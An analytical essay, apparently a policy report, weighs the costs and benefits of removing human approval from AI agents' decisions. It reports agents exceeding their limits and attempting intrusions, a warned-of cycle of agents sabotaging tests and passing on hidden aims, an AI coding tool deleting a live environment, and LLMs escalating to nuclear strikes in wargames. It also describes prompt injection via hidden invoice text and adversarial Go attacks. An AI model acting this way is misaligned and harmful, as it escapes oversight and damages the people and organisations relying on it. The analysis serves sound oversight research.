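Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each makes a serious mistake on one day in a hundred. If the mistakes are independent, about ten agents go wrong each day, and staff can repair the damage as it comes. If every copy instead fails on the same unusual input, which appears one day in a hundred, all 1,000 fail on that day and none fail on the other 99. The average number of mistakes is the same, but 1,000 simultaneous failures would be a disaster for a company that could handle ten a day.

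Using AI to check AI has a similar weakness. If two reviewers each independently miss a tenth of the errors, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, one in ten still gets through. A human reviewer who misses more errors than the copy could therefore be more useful, as long as the human misses different errors from the first reviewer.

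Agents' failures seem to cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again, or handing the task to a copy, would not have helped with the third it always failed.

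Clustering also complicates the claim that errors accumulate as a task gets longer. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows the risk of failure to change during a task, and the risk appeared to fall as the task went on. Ord then gave up his assumption of a constant risk. Agents may be recovering from their errors, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that the curves cannot establish this. If each task has its own constant risk, the hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly easy ones, so the average risk falls even though no task has become safer. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between the two explanations.

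The answer affects where a restrained rival should put its approvers. If agents recover from most errors, long tasks need fewer checks than the 37 per cent calculation suggests. If there are some tasks that agents can't do, a person is most useful at the start, deciding which tasks to hand over.

An error can also spread from one model to its successors. Pistillo and colleagues describe a cycle in which agents with undesirable aims help train the next model, pass those aims on and sabotage the tests that would reveal them. Each successor would be more capable and so could do more harm. They are warning about a possible future, but they estimate that people already review less than 0.01 per cent of agents' activity at the leading companies.

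### Good options abandoned too early

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when agents run a whole research project. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

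The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one fault in the software around the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors, which proved too pessimistic.

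Even so, the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own first ideas, but discarded them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again, so they spent most of the six days doing competent work on poor ideas.

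Other AI systems checked the work, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the flaws that the human graders later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. In the formula above, *d* counts only the errors an agent both detects and repairs, and the agents repaired few of the many errors they detected. The AI reviewers never had a good paper to judge, so they might have rejected any paper.

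This experiment is small, covering only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced nearly all the same failures, which suggests that switching to another company's model doesn't remove them. Newer models may do better, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI in METR's November 2026 tests, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

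Judging by these results, a rival that keeps human approval would do best to use a small amount of it at well-chosen times. A researcher who checked on the agents after ten hours might have sent them back to the ideas they had dropped. That could have taken the researcher an hour and saved most of a week.

A whole company could get stuck in a similar way. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, models a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model from a very large set of options. Each agent predicts the profit from every option and picks the one with the highest prediction, but it learns only about the options it tries. If an agent expects a profit of 8 from option A and 7 from option B, when B would really bring 12, it chooses A, earns 8 as predicted and has no reason to try B. Economists call this a self-confirming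 equilibrium, because the firm's experience never contradicts its mistaken belief.

In the model, the agents' predictions about their chosen strategies become almost perfect, and innovation largely stops long before they have exhausted the catalogue. A manager can restart the search by adding a new kind of business model, but may not want to if profits are already high. Firms run by people can stop innovating for the same reasons. The model assumes that people can discover options outside the catalogue, so it does not test whether AI could do so.

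This kind of lock-in is hard to catch through human approval, because a manager who approves each choice of A sees an accurate forecast and a good profit. A firm that keeps human approval gains an advantage only if someone there also proposes alternatives to A.

### A trading program in unfamiliar conditions

In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight no longer used. When the market opened on 1 August, incoming customer orders switched this function on. It kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders, and made more than four million trades while handling 212 of them.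 Knight needed emergency funding within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

Staff were present throughout but did not stop the losses in time. They had received automatic emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there too. Nobody could have approved each trade at that speed, but a second technician could have checked the installation beforehand. Knight had no rule requiring this. An automatic loss limit could also have halted the program without human involvement.

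Knight's software followed fixed rules and could not recognise that its trades made no sense. A modern AI agent might recognise this, so the case is better evidence of how fast unsupervised software can do damage than of how often AI agents will do it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p*₀ be the chance of an error without human approval, *p*₁ the chance with it, *L* the average loss from an error and *c* the cost of one approval, including the delay. Sign-off pays when

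(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *c*

If a $20 check cuts the chance of an error from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it is worth doing when an error costs more than $2,000. By this rule, a company would let agents grant $50 refunds without approval but require human approval for $50,000 payments. A $200 check of the installation at Knight would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the $460 million loss by just one in 2.3 million.

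Rare, very large losses can determine whether human approval is worth its cost. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions without approval and gets 200 wrong. Of these errors, 199 cost $500 each, about $100,000 in all, and one costs $5 million. Having reviewers approve every decision at $20 each would cost $200,000. If they catch half of the small errors, they save only about $50,000, which is less than they cost. If they also halve the chance of the $5 million error, they save another $2.5 million on average. The value of approval therefore depends mostly on whether reviewers would recognise the one dangerous decision among thousands of routine ones.

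A company can easily misjudge this from its own records. If the $5 million error occurs on average once in 10,000 decisions, a company has about a 37 per cent chance of making 10,000 decisions without it. More than a third of the companies that abolished approval would see only the savings, and competitors might imitate them. Averages also understate the harm of a loss large enough to bankrupt a company, because the company would have no later savings to offset it. An opponent can make a rare error common by deliberately provoking it.

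Some companies have brought people back after replacing them with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, let an AI assistant answer customers without human approval and said the assistant did the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring staff so that customers could always reach a person. The reversal was partial, since Klarna kept the assistant, and it was more about replacing workers than about removing approval.

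A case at Amazon comes closer. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers in its cloud business had let an AI coding tool change a live system without the usual approval from a second person. The tool deleted and rebuilt the system's environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's excessive access rights, not the AI, and said the disruption was limited. Afterwards it required a colleague's review for access to live systems. Two cases can't show how often companies regret removing approval, since those that remove it without trouble have little reason to report it.

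### Pauses against time saved

In 2026, agents at the leading AI developers acted outside their limits, and some tried to break into other organisations' systems. Pistillo and colleagues write that the incidents involved all the leading companies and began with agents used internally. People at these companies still approved the major decisions, so the incidents resulted from light supervision rather than full delegation.

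The response delayed training at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until the end of that month, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

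Suppose full delegation makes a company's research *R* times as fast as that of a rival that keeps human approval, and an incident then halts the company's work for *P* weeks while the rival continues. The company needs *P*/(*R* − 1) weeks of uninterrupted work to make up the lost progress. After a two-week halt, it needs two weeks if *R* is 2 and 20 weeks if *R* is 1.1. With a two-week halt every six months, a company with an *R* of 1.05 would make less progress than its rival.

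Nobody has published a measurement of *R* for AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this was with supervised AI, so *R* may be far below 2. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

The pauses also stopped only part of the companies' work, so they delayed it by less than their full length. Managers ordered the pauses. A company that had delegated this decision to AI too might have lost no time in August, but it would have continued training with the fault in place.

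## Whether rivals can exploit a fully automated decision-maker

An opponent who discovers a flaw in a system can wait to exploit it until doing so would cause the most damage. An unsupervised system could therefore work well in ordinary use and still lose badly to an opponent who has studied it.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each choose heads or tails in secret and reveal their coins together. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match, and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the player who wants them to differ shows heads 60 per cent of the time. An opponent who has noticed will always show heads, and the first player's average result per round is

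0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2

A decision rule's exploitability is how much an opponent who has learned the rule can gain against it, compared with the result when both sides play as well as possible. That result is zero in this game, so the player's exploitability is 0.2. A player who shows heads at random exactly half the time has an exploitability of zero.

The opponent first has to notice the habit. The player shows about 60 heads in 100 rounds, and a fair coin would produce 60 or more only about 3 per cent of the time, so 100 observations are fairly reliable evidence of the habit. An opponent who sees a general make one comparable decision a month would need more than eight years to collect them. If an AI system makes the decisions and the opponent can buy, rent or steal a copy, the opponent may be able to collect 100 observations in seconds without the owner knowing.

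Using the same system everywhere multiplies the loss. If a firm runs the program in 1,000 markets with a stake of 1 in each, an opponent who has learned its habit gains 200 a round. An opponent facing 1,000 traders with different habits would have to study each one. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warns that every instance of a language model has the same biases. In their Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. An opponent who knew this could have prepared for the invasion years ahead.

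### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Experiments in Go show that a program can play far better than any human and still be highly exploitable. Go players place stones on a board to surround territory, and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

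Researchers trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing itself, which rewards good play in general, but the attacker was rewarded only for beating KataGo. The attacker used the copy to predict KataGo's replies when planning a move, but it had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's neural network. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

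The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. The attacker induced KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

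Further training produced a new attacker that exploited a deeper weakness. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

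The attacker beats KataGo but plays so badly that it loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. A rival could therefore exploit a fully automated opponent without having better AI.

People can also use the method without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He still needed enough skill to steer the game towards a ring, so a beginner might not be able to do the same.

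### Whether stronger programs are harder to exploit

KataGo became harder to beat when it looked further ahead. At 10 million search steps per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 72 per cent over 50 games, but a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. An actor that removed human approval to save minutes could not use a defence this slow.

KataGo's developers tried another defence, starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then won hardly any games, but after more training the attacker won 47 per cent of games against a defended version of KataGo using 4,096 search steps.

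Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one of the others, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design had caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

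| Defence | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91 per cent |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42 per cent |
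| Different neural network | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78 per cent |

The defences increased the resources needed for attacks and sometimes made them less effective. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But every defended program was still easier to fool than a human player, who has no trouble with any of these rings. Stronger play and special training therefore made Go programs harder to exploit, but not impossible to exploit.

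It is unclear how far this applies outside Go. Tseng and colleagues chose the game because an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, which should favour the defender. But they suspect that self-play caused the weakness, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet a strange strategy. AI systems that learn from more varied experience might not share this flaw, though attackers have many more options outside a board game.

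### Misleading agents, sensors and trading programs

An AI agent built on a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a web page, an email or a document, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the owner, which is called prompt injection. For example, an attacker might use a hidden line in an invoice to tell a payments agent that the supplier has a new bank account. The attacker doesn't have to break into the company's network, and can test wordings on the same commercial model until one works.

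Developers train models to ignore such commands and add software that filters them out. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks. The inventors had reported that most of these defences stopped almost every attack, but the team got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. As in Go, defences that worked against known attacks failed against attacks designed to beat them.

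Simple tricks can also defeat military sensors. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test for the Pentagon's research agency in which eight US Marines tried to approach a robot that had spent days learning to detect people. The robot detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. This was an exercise with an experimental system, but a real enemy would have more reason to look for such tricks.

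Two Norwegian traders worked out by hand how an American broker's program changed its prices after each trade in rarely traded shares. They bought small amounts to push up the program's price, then sold it a larger holding at the higher price. Their profits came to tens of thousands of dollars. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them of market manipulation in 2012.

### Whether a human approver would have stopped them

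| Exploit | Probable effect of human approval |
|---|---|
| Passing too early in Go | Stops it, if the approver knows the computer scoring rules |
| The ring in Go | Stops it, if the approver can play and will overrule a program that is 99 per cent confident |
| A false bank account in an invoice | Stops it if the approver sees the changed account, but not if they see only the agent's summary |
| Marines under a cardboard box | Stops it, if the approver watches the video |
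| Manipulated share prices | Too slow for each price, but a daily review of losses might reveal the pattern |

Human approval helps in most of these cases because people and programs have different blind spots, but only if the approver looks at the evidence directly and is willing to disagree. A Go player who overruled KataGo whenever its move looked odd would usually make its play worse. The most useful approver would intervene only when a ring of stones began to form, which requires already knowing about the attack.

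Attackers can exploit human approval rules too. If a company requires approval for payments above $10,000, a fraudster can request several payments of $9,900. An attacker can also flood reviewers with harmless requests until they stop reading carefully.

People fall for deception as well. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers. Russian drone operators reported the decoys' positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired at least ten cruise missiles at them, a Ukrainian official told the Washington Post. People chose these targets, so human approval did not prevent the mistake.

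Even rare deception can cancel the savings from full delegation. If human approval costs $20 per payment, it breaks even by preventing one $10,000 fraud in every 500 payments. Unlike accidental errors, deception may also become more common once it works, because the attacker will repeat it and others may copy it.

### Randomness, retraining and variety

In matching pennies, a player who picks heads or tails with equal probability can't be exploited. Armies vary their patrol routes for the same reason. Randomizing works when several actions are about equally good, but it would not help the Go program KataGo, which misevaluates ring-shaped groups of stones, and a bank can't approve loans at random.

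Language models already vary their answers, but this gives limited protection. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models in many versions, asking each question five times with the options shuffled. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. But a model that gives the same answer four times out of five would still lose 0.6 a round on average at matching pennies against a rival that knows its usual answer. The variation also followed patterns. For example, seven of the eight models were most likely to recommend a nuclear threat or strike when they were advising North Korea.

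Frequent retraining gives an opponent less time to use what it has learned. If finding an exploit takes ten days and the owner retrains the system every 30, the opponent can use the exploit for 20 days, but if the owner retrains it weekly, the opponent never can. This assumes that retraining removes the old weakness each time. In Go, new forms of the ring attack still worked after retraining, so attackers could adapt an earlier attack instead of starting again.

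In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. A defender that sees every attack early can therefore keep up while using far less computing than the attacker. In war, however, an enemy may keep its attack secret until the decisive battle.

An owner could also use several different models, so that one exploit doesn't defeat them all. Wang and colleagues' attacker, trained only on KataGo, won just 6 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Variety therefore gave good protection against the automated attack but much less against people who understood the principle. Human players went on to beat several other leading programs with the ring.

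Models from different companies can also be similar. Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs and found significant differences on escalation in 27 of the 28 pairs, but none on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. A government that consulted three models about seeking nuclear weapons might get almost the same advice from all three.

Human organisations are predictable too, as supporters of full delegation can point out. Armies follow written doctrine, and banks publish their lending criteria. An AI decision-maker differs mainly in how quickly a rival can learn to fool it and in how many places the rival can use what it learns. A rival with a copy of the AI can run it a million times to find out what would fool it. It can't do that with a general, and his successor may have different habits.

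### A response that nobody can call off

A predictable system can also help its owner, because rivals may avoid provoking it if they know it will respond. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling argued that giving up the power to back down can make a threat more credible. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve or crash.

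Suppose a state would gain 10 by seizing a border town and lose 100 if its opponent retaliated. It will hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 10 per cent. If retaliation would also be disastrous for the opponent, the state may expect the opponent's leader to back down, put the chance at 5 per cent, and seize the town. If it believes that a machine will retaliate without human approval, it may put the chance near 100 per cent and hold back.

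*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested automated nuclear threats on British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO not to intervene. Some read a vague threat, some an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and some an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones. All three samples gave some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent.

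Automation also had drawbacks for the side making the threat. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Members of the public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, although the MPs did not. These were survey answers, and leaders in a real crisis might react differently.

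The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, the best-known historical example of delegation, left the final launch decision to a person. Once switched on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a bunker.

An automatic threat deters only if the rival knows about it and believes that nobody can switch it off. But a rival that knows what triggers the response can exploit it, for instance by seizing territory in steps too small to set it off. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* lists another of Schelling's conditions, that the rival must expect to escape punishment if it complies. If the system is prone to false alarms, the rival is less sure of this and might strike first.

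Schelling's argument also supports using a simple mechanism rather than a general-purpose AI. An AI that weighs the consequences might decide, as a human leader might, that retaliation is pointless. The commitment comes from a fixed rule that applies whatever the consequences. A state could therefore make this kind of threat by adopting one such rule while keeping human approval for all its other decisions.

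### Escalation in wargames with human players

The American research organisation RAND explored these effects in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. People played China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all four had many autonomous weapons. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives the sequence of moves.

In a wargame, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous during exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, while China only watched. China's AI then ordered a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent submarine-hunting aircraft, China shot down uncrewed ones. The allies then sank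 a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a mass missile attack, the allied fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

Japan and the United States had relied mainly on people to make decisions and on machines to face the danger. China had done the reverse. According to the foundation's account, RAND judged China's arrangement much more likely to escalate, because machines acted before people could intervene and the losses were human. But it also gave China the initiative, while the allies mostly reacted. This supports the idea that delegation brings an advantage, though here it came with a war that neither side had planned. But this was only one game, and the sides differed in who faced the danger as well as who made the decisions.

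RAND also found that players changed their weapons' level of autonomy to signal resolve, and that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Having sailors aboard a ship helps commit their government to respond to an attack, since it would find their deaths hard to ignore.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled experiment from 2023, in which 29 experienced security professionals faced a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers split them randomly into two groups and told only one group how advanced the rival's AI was. The groups' initial responses did not differ significantly, but with so few players, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The players also assumed that human leaders would stay in charge on both sides, so they were not responding to full delegation.

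### Language models as national leaders

In newer wargames, language models make the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

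GPT-5.2's games show how opponents can exploit a predictable policy. In scenarios without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then exercised it. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four games. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini then cited its record of restraint in predicting a conventional attack. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war.

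A rule learned in one situation can therefore mislead an opponent who relies on it in another. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios, but anyone who studies a rival's AI in peacetime and expects it to behave the same way in war faces the same danger.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games, from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 86 per cent for Claude. None chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing badly. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which all five models tested were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation.

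Jensen and colleagues' models chose a nuclear threat or strike less often, in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers about escalation. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a game contains many decisions. A model that chose a threat or strike 8 per cent of the time, independently each turn, would do so at least once in 71 per cent of 15-turn games.

League and Dawson suspect that the design of the games causes much of the escalation. In their own game, models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and could set their own aims and write their own moves. The models avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

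None of these experiments compared the same AI with and without a human approver, so they don't measure how much human approval would reduce escalation. An approver could at least have proposed the concessions that Payne's models never tried. But if League and Dawson are right about goals, the most important human decision is which goal to give the AI before the crisis.

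## How citizens, customers, allies and opponents respond

An organisation that removes human approval still depends on the cooperation of people who never try to fool its AI. A tax office relies on most citizens to pay without being forced, a company relies on its customers, and an army relies on allies to let it use their ports and airfields. If these people object to decisions that no human approved, they can withdraw their help, and the organisation loses part of what it gained by removing approval.

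Governments are especially exposed to how people respond because they need more obedience than they can enforce. A government has legitimacy when people accept its right to decide even if they dislike the decision. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that belief in the legitimacy of the police and courts influenced whether people obeyed the law more than fear of punishment did.

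If people stop seeing automated decisions as legitimate, their appeals can use up the time that automation saves. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, and automation saves half an hour of checking on each, or 500,000 hours in total. If each appeal takes an official five hours, the agency still saves 400,000 hours when 2 per cent of people appeal, but nothing when 10 per cent do. Courts can make this worse, because if software applies the same unlawful rule to everyone, one judgment can undermine every decision. When officials decide cases individually, a judge who finds a mistake usually corrects only that case.

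Only the costs that return to the organisation weaken its motive to delegate. Let *G* be its gain from delegating, *H* the harm to other people, and *r* the share of that harm that comes back to it as refunds, damages or lost cooperation. Delegating pays as long as

*G* > *rH*

If delegation saves an agency $10 million and does $30 million of harm, society is $20 million worse off. But the agency still gains $4 million if it bears only a fifth of the harm.

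### Three automated benefit systems

Three governments learned this after automating the search for benefit fraud and overpayment.

| System | Scale | Errors | Repayment and compensation | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | About A$1.76 billion claimed from some 433,000 people | About one in five early letters led to no debt, and the calculation method was unlawful | A$751 million refunded, A$112 million in compensation in 2021 and another A$475 million agreed in 2025 | A royal commission, set up by the next government |
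| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | 62,784 fraud findings later reviewed | 85 per cent wrong when the computer decided alone, 44 per cent when people took part | About $21 million refunded, and a $20 million settlement | The agency's director lost her post, and the state tightened its law |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands, to 2019 | About 26,000 families at first estimate, later more than 40,000 | No comparable rate, because the software scored risk | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim | The cabinet resigned in January 2021 |

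Robodebt looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then correctly reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the system would calculate a debt she did not owe. Officials had previously investigated mismatches between tax records and reported income themselves, but Robodebt left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

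Michigan's unemployment agency used software to compare claimants' records with their employers'. When the records disagreed, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit.

The agency's own review allows a rare comparison between decisions made with and without people. Of the 40,195 findings the computer made alone, 85 per cent were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which people took part. If human involvement had reduced the error rate of the computer's findings to 44 per cent, about 16,500 fewer would have been wrong. However, the agency had not assigned cases at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

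The Dutch tax authority kept a human check, but the check gave families little protection. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that gave some benefit applicants a higher risk score for not being Dutch. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being told why the model had selected them. The authority often reclaimed a family's whole benefit over a small error, which could leave the family owing tens of thousands of euros.

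The Australian government eventually bore much of the harm from Robodebt. According to the royal commission's 2023 report, the scheme cost the government over A$500 million more than it saved, even before the second settlement. Michigan paid much less, settling for $20 million, or under $500 for each wrong finding.

The politicians responsible faced consequences late, if at all. The Australian government did not concede in court that a Robodebt debt was unlawful until November 2019. By then Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as a minister in 2015, had become prime minister and won an election. The Dutch cabinet resigned two months before an election that was already due. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats, and he led the next government. A leader who expects the savings now and the lawsuits after the next election may therefore delegate even when the state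 will lose money overall.

All three systems were simple, so their error rates are weak evidence about modern AI. A language model that could read the woman's payslips would probably have detected that she earned nothing while on benefits. People also approved the schemes. Australian officials, for example, went ahead with Robodebt despite internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging income was inconsistent with the law. A better program using the same method might have produced the same debts.

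Modern AI would share that speed and uniformity. Australia's welfare agency went from sending about 20,000 such letters a year to about 20,000 a week, so the mistake reached hundreds of thousands of people before a court ruled on it. Modern AI could also write each person a fluent explanation and answer objections immediately. That might catch mistakes early, but it might also persuade people to pay debts they do not owe, which would delay the agency's discovery of the fault even further.

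### Customers and insurers

Customers say in surveys that they dislike automated service, but they sometimes pay extra for it. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, 64 per cent said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and 53 per cent said they would consider switching to a competitor over it. Their main worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. Yet the price-comparison company Obi found in 2025 that an average ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 with Waymo, whose cars have no driver, and $15.58 with Uber. People evidently accept full automation when they like the result. Unlike a taxi passenger, who can judge a ride within minutes, a patient or borrower may never learn whether the software decided well.

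A company also remains liable for what its software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent that made the same promise to 100,000 passengers.

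Insurance normally lets a company spread such losses, but some insurers no longer want to cover them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once. An exclusion raises *r* because the company must then pay for its agents' mistakes itself.

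Insurers do not object to automation in itself. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. An insurer with data like these could charge the driverless company less. AI agents that do office work have no comparable record yet, so a firm that keeps human approval may find it easier to get insurance.

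### Allies who withhold help

Allies can take away capabilities that faster decisions cannot replace. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let about 62,000 American troops use the country to invade Iraq from the north, and the United States had to change its plan. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal. Neither dispute was about AI, but an ally that considered strikes without human approval unlawful could withhold bases or targeting data in the same way. The army that lost this support would have fewer targets it could strike, however quickly it made decisions.

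In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned if it let AI systems design their successors with minimal oversight, because a loss of control would threaten those allies too.

### Sabotage by rival states

States have often allied against a neighbour that was growing too strong. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals will act more directly against a state that comes close to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), by sabotaging its project before it can dominate them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

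The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and tampering with models, and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supplies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents the Allies' sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons programme and later cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's.

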